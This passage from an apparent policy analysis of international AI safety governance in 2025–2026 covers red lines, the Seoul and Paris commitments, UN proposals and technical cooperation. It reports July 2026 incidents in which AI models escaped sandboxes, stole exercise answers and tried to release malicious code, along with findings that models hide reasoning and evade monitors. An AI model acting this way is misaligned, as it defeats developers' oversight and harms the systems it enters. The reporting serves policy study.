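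The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, whose staff had signed the experts' statement, worked with Concordia AI to put red lines and earlier warning signs into a risk framework for developers in July 2025. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and several other dangers, and the lab's researchers tested 18 leading models against its red lines and warning signs. Governments have not visibly adopted the red lines. The safety measures that Concordia AI lists from the action plan, which was published in the same week and city as the statement, include testing and emergency response but no red lines, and the American and Chinese announcements of September 2026 do not contain the term either.

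The understanding on military AI is the only item that looks like a red line, but it differs from what the scientists wanted because it restricts how armed forces use AI rather than how the models behave. Nobody has proposed a way to check compliance. The scientists also wanted an international body, which the United States refused outright. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has supported discussing such an institution at the UN since 2023, as the American campaign group MIRI documents in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). China risks little by taking this position as long as Washington refuses, so it is hard to tell how much verification Beijing would accept.

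### The case against talking, and the arms-control reply

Sceptics object that the people in these dialogues cannot get governments to act. Their objection is supported by the fact that governments have not agreed on a single red line after three years of statements by some of the field's most famous scientists. It applies more strongly to the Western side, whose signatories in Shanghai had no official role, than to the Chinese side, where several signatories worked for state-backed bodies. But because of these state ties, a Chinese expert may be repeating a permitted position, and a Western colleague may mistake it for a personal belief.

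A second suspicion is that a government might use talks to gain time or gather intelligence. A country that is behind could discuss safety for years while it catches up, and press its rival to relax controls to keep relations good. There is no public evidence that IDAIS has served either purpose. Its statements cover goals and institutions, with little about how to build a model. The risk would grow if Bessent's exchange of testing methods went ahead, because some techniques for testing a dangerous capability also help to produce it.

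Export controls are the most concrete part of the sceptics' case. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the large disputes the presidents left unresolved, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a similar contradiction in September, when Trump rejected guardrails in public while American officials discussed them with the Chinese. Bessent answers that competition has nothing to do with a rule on military decisions. He has a point, since the United States and the Soviet Union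 negotiated over weapons while restricting trade in technology. Keeping the two apart would be harder if an agreement required each side to disclose how many chips it has and what it runs on them.

Supporters of the dialogues point to the Cold War, when, scientists wrote in the Beijing statement, "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". Their best example is the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from both blocs and elsewhere met in a Canadian fishing village. Participants came as individuals, but many had influence at home. In the years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, they discussed how to detect nuclear tests. In the 1960s, American scientists also argued at such meetings that missile defences would only lead both sides to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected that argument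 when American leaders made it to him in 1967, but his government signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972.

Historians disagree about how much of this the scientists caused, since both governments had other reasons to want limits, including the cost. The precedent still shows that experts without authority can be useful. The scientists at Pugwash worked out which limits were technically possible and got the other side used to the reasoning, so officials had ideas to build on when they were ready to negotiate. IDAIS may be doing the same with its work on red lines and emergencies.

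The comparison with nuclear arms control is less encouraging in other respects. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot show what an AI model has learned. Governments owned the weapons, whereas private companies build most frontier AI and were largely absent from the Shanghai list. The test ban left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, and still took six years from the first Pugwash meeting. In London, the IDAIS scientists were warning about what attackers would be able to do within one year.

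## Commitments sought from governments and companies

The scientists who met in Shanghai and London could only make requests. Over the same period, campaigners, UN officials and some governments sought firmer promises. The contributors to the Singapore Consensus did not promise that anyone would do the research it describes. A commitment goes further by specifying who must do what and by when, and by giving outsiders a way to check.

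The table applies these four tests to the main texts.

| Text | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline | How outsiders would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Named companies | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that exceed its limits | February 2025, for the framework | They can read the framework, but mostly cannot check compliance |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | All governments | Agree on enforceable red lines | End of 2026 | Verification that nobody has designed yet |
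| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Governments and developers | Test models before release and consider international oversight | None | Independent evaluations |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Named governments and companies | Disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms, cooperate on testing and warnings | None | Published test findings, except sensitive ones |
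| António Guterres's proposed framework, November 2026 | UN member states | Agree on safeguards, testing and oversight | About November 2027 | Oversight by a body not yet chosen |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, November 2026 | Frontier developers | Stop at agreed levels of capability until safeguards are adequate | None | A shared measure of capability |

Since the Seoul summit, the only texts that set deadlines have been requests that governments have not accepted. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Call did not agree to any deadline.

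### What became of the Seoul commitments

Companies did fairly well on the easier part of their Seoul commitments, which was to publish safety frameworks. The second International AI Safety Report counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, a good result given that there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

The harder commitment was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company could not bring below its own threshold. Each company chose its thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, so outsiders had little to check. Companies could also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if it could not assure their safety in advance. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development, which may well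 be true but was just as true when it made the promise.

The European Union has done the most to turn the Seoul commitments into obligations. Companies can show that they comply with its AI Act by following a code of practice, which requires them to write a safety framework, define unacceptable levels of risk and give the framework to the EU AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, although Mistral had published no framework in time for the Paris summit. Meta refused to sign. The code is the most likely way for the Seoul commitments to survive if companies lose interest in them, but only in Europe, and the companies still propose the thresholds.

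The main summit series added little on frontier safety at its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi. Leading developers made new voluntary commitments to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These commitments are useful, but they don't address what a company should do about a dangerous model. Governments again set no risk thresholds. More than 80 countries backed the closing declaration, including both the United States and China, which had not both backed the declaration at either Seoul or Paris. Their support was probably not difficult to get, because the declaration committed them to so little on safety.

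### A deadline for red lines

In September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, campaigners published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 50 organisations and 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

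The signatories wanted governments to build on the companies' voluntary promises and hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. They left governments to decide which behaviours and uses to ban. This probably made it easier for so many people to sign, but it meant governments could not simply accept or reject the proposal. The signatories attributed the short deadline to the speed of the technology, writing that many experts expected meaningful human control to become increasingly difficult within a few years.

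Besides campaigners and academics, the individual signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines include Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments under the name Zhipu. Tang's signature suggests that red lines have some support in China's AI industry, but it doesn't oblige Z.ai to do anything.

As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed on any red line for the behaviour of AI models or opened negotiations on one. With less than four weeks left, they will almost certainly miss the deadline.

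Fifteen months was never a realistic deadline for negotiating an enforceable treaty, particularly one whose verification methods do not yet exist. The signatories could fairly reply that a slower timetable would be useless if the technology advanced faster than the negotiations. Their call could still lead to something smaller, such as a General Assembly resolution that opens negotiations. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that he wanted urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument in a related area, lethal autonomous weapons, repeating an earlier call, but he asked only for a "framework" for frontier AI.

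### The incidents of July 2026

A series of accidents moved governments in the autumn of 2026. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, describes them in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and stole the answers to the exercise they had been set. In a second group of incidents, several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which were also not supposed to have internet access, entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

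Barrot notes that both companies had already committed to making their models more secure. He does not say which commitment he means, but both had signed one in Seoul. The companies did not necessarily break their Seoul promises, because each had written its own thresholds, but the incidents showed that a company can publish a framework and still lose control of a model during a test.

France held the presidency of the Security Council in September and called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attended in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined remotely. Barrot calls the meeting the first step in an international effort at regulation that will take time but is "irreversible". Describing it as the first step in a slow process is a reasonable answer to people who complain that such meetings produce nothing. The claim that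 the process is irreversible is harder to accept, since governments had also expected to build on Bletchley and Seoul, and France's own summit then abandoned most of that work.

Two days before the Security Council met, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The leaders who signed it declared that the most advanced models must stay under human control. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, they wanted companies to be more open, test models for safety before deployment and accept independent evaluations. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they wanted the testing to be mandatory.

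The leaders also promised to consider, though not to create, an international mechanism that would set common standards and help countries share information about incidents. This is the most ambitious part of the call, and it could eventually produce the body that the Chinese and Western scientists had asked for in Shanghai.

The first to sign were the leaders of the European Commission and 21 countries, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and France were not among them, although France was about to bring the subject to the Security Council. By 20 November, 32 countries had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

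### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026, 21 months after the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris on AI risks, a subject critics had accused the summit of neglecting. The signatories of the resulting Paris Call named loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks they meant to address. None of these risks appeared in the 2025 summit statement.

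The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, which includes six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as did four civil-society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The statement stayed open to others, and by the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The UK had refused to sign the 2025 statement, so its signature suggests the 2026 text came closer to what it wanted on national security.

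The absences are more important than the signatures. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but did not sign for the United States. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November either. The only governments that signed are therefore those whose companies build few frontier models, and two of the largest American developers did not sign.

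The firmness of each promise depends on its verb. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to build mechanisms that can shut down any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. The second promise is probably the most valuable in the document, because it covers the stages at which the July incidents happened. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation. Governments and companies jointly agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

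Other passages are much weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that does not currently let evaluators in could therefore cite its existing practices to refuse them. On open-weight models, developers only acknowledge that people can remove safeguards and that this matters. All the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

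They also commit to complying strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This adds little where a country has no such standards, so its effect depends on what each government does at home.

The signatories were still changing the wording as they published it. The Canadian version describes an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to the list. This is a good addition because verification would let rivals trust each other's promises, but none of the document's commitments mention it.

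Suppose a company that signed the Paris Call found, while training a new model, that the model had copied itself onto an outside server. The company should be able to shut down the copies it controls. It should also disclose the risk, but the Paris Call does not specify when or to whom. It might warn governments and other companies, since it has recognised the value of doing so. It might let an outside evaluator investigate if it thought this appropriate. Once it believed it had fixed the fault, it could resume training, because the signatories set no level of risk at which a developer must stop.

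CeSIA, a French AI safety group that had helped organise the red lines campaign, complained that the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement. The complaint is fair, because the governments and companies set no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties and appointed nobody to check what each signatory had done.

Macron gave a more positive account of the meeting, saying participants had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of serious incident alerts, and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Two weeks later he offered a better answer to the critics. In a video message to a UN summit, reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles in return for market access. He said 18 heads of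 state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then.

Signatories could enforce the Paris Call by denying market access to developers that don't comply, without waiting for the United States or China. The EU already does something similar by requiring foreign developers to follow the AI Act if they want to sell there. But the signatories would first have to replace phrases such as "where appropriate" with requirements that a regulator could test. They would also have to accept losing a popular model if its developer refused to comply, and none of them has said it would.

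The Paris Call could also give the safety institutes more to do. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, and they recognise that the Network can help make test results comparable between countries. Its members would first have to agree on how to interpret results, which their first guidance did not cover. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when it will hold the presidency. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain could at least raise the standards with the two governments whose absence matters most.

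### The UN panel, the dialogue and a framework within a year

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report each year on the evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss policy. The first was in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027.

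Neither the panel nor the dialogue can commit a country to anything, because the panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and countries that attend the dialogue have no duty to agree. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026 but could not block them. The two bodies do offer wider membership than any other route. Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives every country the same evidence and the dialogue gives each a voice. He also said that 111 of the countries at the first dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

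On 23 November 2026, Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that lack the means to implement these measures. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that others could learn from them.

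Reports differ on what Guterres asked for. According to Xinhua, he urged member states to develop the framework within a year, but allAfrica quotes his call from Bridgetown as asking them to "begin discussions" on one. Governments could do that within a year and still have no framework. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to hold them to the deadline.

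His envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had lowered expectations three days earlier. Global Issues quotes him as saying of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. He also said the summit would not negotiate an outcome, though he expected pledges and calls to action. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and he expected Chinese experts to attend.

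Gill's description is a sensible reply to the objection that the framework would lack force. He said high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team would gain more from shared tests and training than from a treaty it could not carry out. The summit's Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity accordingly asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in the Global South.

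This reply is less convincing for the companies that build frontier AI. Guterres told the Security Council that AI developers should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. But regulators made those industries accountable by licensing products and withdrawing them from sale, which a framework that "is not regulation" cannot do. Governments will have to write the framework into national law to make it more than advice.

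Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said that it should be "a condition of the sale". She also thought that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Like Macron, she wanted to use the power of the buyer. A developer could decline to sell to a customer as small as Barbados, but it would find that harder if a large group of countries wrote the same clause into their contracts.

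Singapore's proposal for a UN framework convention would go further than Guterres's because a convention is a treaty. Countries could adopt one after the other, trying out common tests under a loose framework before making some of them binding. President Trump's opposition to global rules that could constrain AI makes either difficult.

### What the companies asked for

Some of the most specific proposals of 2026 came from the companies. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. By the middle of the month, Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026) reported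 that the industry's giants were calling for a slowdown.

Not everyone in the industry agreed. The heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to move ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The companies that did agree got little support from Washington. President Trump played down the danger, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026), and in September he brought executives together to sign an agreement that focused on self-regulation.

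Amodei gave more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for legislation to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

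Evaluators who work inside a company could check whether the developer keeps to its own framework, which the Seoul commitments never allowed. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's September statement had asked for similar access. The waiting period would also be easy to state in an international agreement, since a number of days means the same thing in every country. But Amodei was proposing a national law. If it were extended abroad, other governments would need a way to know when a foreign company had finished a stronger model and what it was using the model for.

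David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Compulsory assessments and testing could burden a small company more than Anthropic. The charge fits the waiting period less well, because waiting would slow the companies with the strongest models and give others time to catch up. For the same reason, a company would be unwise to adopt the waiting period alone.

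On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Of all the proposals since Paris, this comes closest to the common risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to have by February 2025, although the companies would set the limits.

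OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. A model with lower perplexity predicts text better and is generally more capable. Perplexity is attractive for an international agreement because it is a single number that anyone can calculate by running the model on an agreed set of texts. Inspectors would not need the kind of dangerous test questions that governments are reluctant to share.

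Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work with OpenAI, but he had serious doubts about the measure. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. A threshold based on perplexity alone might also encourage companies to build dangerous models through reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of text.

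OpenAI and Anthropic are at least arguing about where to set a limit and how to measure it, which governments have not yet done together. Neither proposal has a date, and no Chinese developer has joined. American laboratories would find it hard to keep accepting a limit that applied only to them, since the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind.

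## Whether technical cooperation can stand in for political agreement

Governments have no common limit on frontier AI, but researchers and testing bodies have kept working together since Paris. Some of their supporters treat this as a reason to worry less about what the summit left out. Nobody seems to have set out the reasoning in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. What matters is that someone does the work critics found missing in Paris, whether or not leaders do it at a summit.
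2. Researchers, safety institutes and track-two dialogues are doing that work.
3. The people who build and regulate frontier AI act on the results.
4. All of this happens fast enough to keep up with the technology.

Max Tegmark came closest to making this argument when he presented the Singapore conference as proof that people still agreed about AI safety. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by Singaporean officials, was the most hopeful about the Singapore Consensus's influence. It expected governments and developers to use the Consensus as a research roadmap and a common language for international projects, including in Southeast Asia. But it also called the Consensus a beginning and "not an endpoint", which stops short of claiming that it made up for the lack of political agreement in Paris.

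### Does it have to happen at a summit?

Some technical cooperation clearly doesn't depend on a summit. On 30 July 2025, when no summit was taking place, Britain's safety institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The fund started with more than £15 million and the backing of Canada's safety institute, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and several research funders, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

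The main objection is that summits bring together people who can commit money and change laws. The fund's later history partly supports this. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* records that both companies confirmed their contributions at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the total rose to £27 million. Companies like to have an occasion to announce contributions. But the fund had raised more than half the money without one, and OpenAI might well have contributed anyway.

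The objection is much stronger when the summit fails to produce a commitment, such as a risk threshold. In the 2026 edition of the Consensus, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that scientists "will need help from the policy community as well". Technical cooperation can therefore replace the technical work a summit would have produced, but not the decisions that only leaders can make.

### How much of the work is getting done?

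Shortly after the 2024 Seoul summit, Courtney Lang of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed three tasks for the planned network of safety institutes: developing ways to test advanced models and quantify emerging risks, taking those methods to international standards bodies, and working with companies and civil society. Her list is a fair way to judge the network because she wanted it to succeed and wrote before the arguments over the Paris summit began.

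The institutes have done best at the third task. Industry representatives joined the members' meeting in San Diego, for example. The institutes' work on testing has produced agreement on how to run simple automated evaluations but not on how to judge the severe risks. Their guidance on standards is still only advisory, and there is no sign that an international standards body has adopted it.

A sceptic would say that the institutes have done the easy parts and left the hard ones. Their defenders can reply that much of the cooperation now takes place outside the ten-member Network. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to work together on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings, according to the AI Security Institute. A joint statement with Germany followed in June, and Britain also released parts of its testing software for others to use. Two friendly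 governments can probably share more than ten can. But these arrangements don't involve China, and none of them requires a government to act on what the testers find.

### Looking for signs of influence

The Singapore Consensus should be easiest to judge by its effect on funding, because its organisers wanted to increase investment in safety research. As of early December 2026, no funder appears to have cited it in a call for proposals.

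The Alignment Project is the best candidate for indirect influence. It supports the kind of research that the Consensus recommends, and it opened 12 weeks after the first edition came out. But the British government justified the fund by citing the International AI Safety Report and did not mention Singapore. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that the launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding. An arrangement with so many partners also takes time to negotiate, so the institute was probably working on it before the Consensus existed.

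The fund's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and chose 60, fewer than one in 13. The winners included economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the results of training more predictable.

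Another grant went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, for an AI system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the checker has as little ability to pursue goals of its own as possible. The 2026 edition of the Consensus also recommends research on this idea. This overlap is better explained by the same people being involved in the fund and the Consensus than by the Consensus influencing the grant. Bengio sat on the fund's advisory board and on both of the Singapore committees, and he and others had published the idea in February 2025, before the first Singapore conference on safety research.

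The AI Security Institute had planned to open a second funding round in the summer of 2026. *The Alignment Project* now says that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Joint funding has therefore grown once and then stalled for now.

Singapore would be the most natural place for the Consensus to influence research spending. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* offered local universities and research institutes support for combining technical research with work on making AI trustworthy. This combination fits the Consensus's agenda, but the national programme already had both aims and gave them as the reasons for the call.

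Chinese researchers have been publishing more on frontier safety. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, and nobody has published figures for how much money reaches independent researchers. An increase of more than half in ten months is encouraging, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how fast other Chinese AI research grew over the same period. The counts also don't show why researchers chose the subject.

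#### Companies, standards and laws

Bengio and colleagues wanted better measures of how companies divide their research effort between people and AI, and of whether safety work is keeping pace with capabilities. Anthropic published something close to this in September 2026, estimating that safety work used about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research driven by AI systems themselves used about 12 per cent.

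The figure is useful, but it covers only one week at one company. Safety research may also need less computing power than training does, so 6 per cent of the computing power could correspond to a larger share of the staff. Anthropic had employees at the Singapore meetings and had its own reasons for measuring the pace of AI research. If other companies published the same figure every year, outsiders could at least see whether it was rising or falling.

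The Network has had a clearer effect on official practice than the Consensus, but its members seem to influence it more than it influences them. NIST said that the principles agreed in San Diego reflected many of the American institute's existing efforts. The Network may help other countries adopt American methods, which would benefit a new institute with few staff, but this doesn't show that cooperation has changed what the Americans do.

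No law, international standard or company safety framework appears to credit the Consensus. The closest policy link is a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, which Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed at a virtual meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland, according to AsiaOne. The Consensus had already named incident reporting as an area of mutual interest. Some influence is plausible because Wong's government organised the exchange, but many other people had also proposed incident reporting.

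Supporters could fairly object that citations are a poor measure of the Consensus's influence. The Consensus built its agenda from earlier ones, so a funder could follow it without having read it. Contributors may also take ideas back to their employers without recording their source. Both points are probably true, but they also make it harder to credit the Consensus with changing anything, because a funder who already had the same priorities would have made the same grants without it.

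#### Knowing and not acting

Bengio and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection. They find that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts and that "many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods". For example, some commercial services had no effective safeguards against people making sexual images of others without their consent.

Bengio and colleagues expected AI investment in 2026 to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies, which means roughly half a trillion dollars. The Alignment Project's £27 million is less than a hundredth of one per cent of that. The comparison is crude, because much of the investment pays for data centres and the fund is only one source of money for safety, but even a hundred such funds would total less than 1 per cent of the investment.

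Companies adopt safety practices when these also protect their own business. Several developers now restrict what their agents can access, since customers won't trust an agent that might delete a database. Technical cooperation can spread such practices quickly, but it helps much less when a safeguard costs the company using it money and mainly protects others. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask for stronger incentives and accountability, which researchers cannot provide.

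### Keeping up with the models

When the Alignment Project began, Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's safety institute, said progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". Recent measurements suggest he was right to worry.

The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

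If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. The table applies this to some intervals in international cooperation.

| Interval | Months | Growth in time horizon at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| First to second edition of the Singapore Consensus | 14 | About 15 times |
| The Network's last joint testing exercise to its first detailed guidance | 12 | About 10 times |
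| Launch of the Alignment Project to its first grants | 7 | About 4 times |

The longer intervals are probably somewhat overstated. An increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, which would give a factor of about 10 between the two editions of the Consensus. The tasks also changed over that time. A longer time horizon doesn't make a model more dangerous by the same factor, since the tasks mostly test software skills and the model still fails half of them. Even so, models change a lot between one round of cooperation and the next. A researcher who received a grant in February 2026 may finish a study of models that nobody uses any more.

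Oversight is getting harder at the same time. Developers often supervise AI agents with monitors, which are usually other language models that read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and can block an action before it does harm. In May 2026 Britain's safety institute predicted that this kind of oversight would weaken unless someone intervened, then tracked the problem while testing frontier models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

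The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when testers ask them to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace readable reasoning. In July, less than five months earlier, the 2026 edition of the Consensus had listed keeping that reasoning honest and readable among its priorities.

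Technical cooperation does have two advantages. First, some of its results stay useful for a long time. A set of exam questions may be useless within a year, but testers will still need complete logs, a margin of error and software that runs the same test in two countries. Second, testers can work fast. The British institute went from a prediction to published measurements in a little over six months, though it worked alone and had access to models before their release. The slow part is getting ten institutes to agree on something and do it together.

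Political negotiation has moved more slowly than technical cooperation, and AI models are changing faster than both. Ministers said in May 2024 that they wanted to identify risk thresholds, but more than 30 months later governments have not agreed on any. Wong seems to have had the slow pace of political agreement in mind when he told leaders to begin with a "practical and flexible approach" (CNA, *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, 2026).

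### Would it have happened without Paris?

If technical cooperation compensated for the summit, one might expect it to have started because of the summit. Most of it started earlier.

| Effort | When it began | Connection with the Paris summit |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | October 2023 | Began 15 months before it |
| Singapore's AI conferences | December 2023 | Tegmark presented the 2025 conference as a reply |
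| The Network | Agreed in May 2024, founded that November | Published its second joint exercise as the summit closed |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Began five months later; the British government gave other reasons |

Some cooperation between governments began before the Network. The Atlantic Council's article describes an agreement, signed before the Seoul summit, between the American and British institutes to develop common approaches to testing. It also describes an April 2024 plan for the American institute and the EU AI Office to build evaluation tools together.

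The Singapore conference of April 2025 is the hardest case because it was more directly about safety research than the 2023 conference and took place ten weeks after Paris, so the summit could have affected its subject. The hosts gave other reasons for holding it, but they had a diplomatic reason not to criticise France, so the timing is better evidence. Ten weeks is not long to choose a date, invite more than 100 busy people and write a consultation draft, which suggests that planning had begun before the summit. Paris probably had more effect on how Tegmark described the conference than on whether it took place.

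The critics already knew about much of this work when they complained. By the summit, the Network had been running for three months and the International AI Safety Report was available, but they thought governments should do more. Offering the Network as compensation would therefore count it twice. Only additions since February 2025 can count, such as the research agenda, the later tests and guidance, and the joint fund.

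The testers still deserve credit for continuing to meet after American policy changed and several institutes or groups lost the word "safety" from their names. A summit that fully embraced their work might have given them more money and a clearer task.

Technical cooperation also does not explain why governments became more active in the autumn of 2026. The accidents that July are a much more obvious cause. Years of scientific reports may have made a real contribution by helping officials understand the accidents when they happened, but this would be hard to prove.

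### A way to keep talking, or a way to avoid deciding

Supporters of technical cooperation can accept most of this and still argue that such work keeps countries talking when they cannot agree politically. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, told a forum on China in September 2026 that countries with different approaches to regulation could still find common ground on safeguards, evaluation and incident reporting. He thought this could help prevent reckless competition (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

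The United States is the best example of technical contact continuing without political agreement, because its institute remained in the Network while its government turned away from wider agreements. American testers still know their foreign colleagues and use some of the same methods. If a future administration wants an agreement, its officials will have those relationships and methods to build on.

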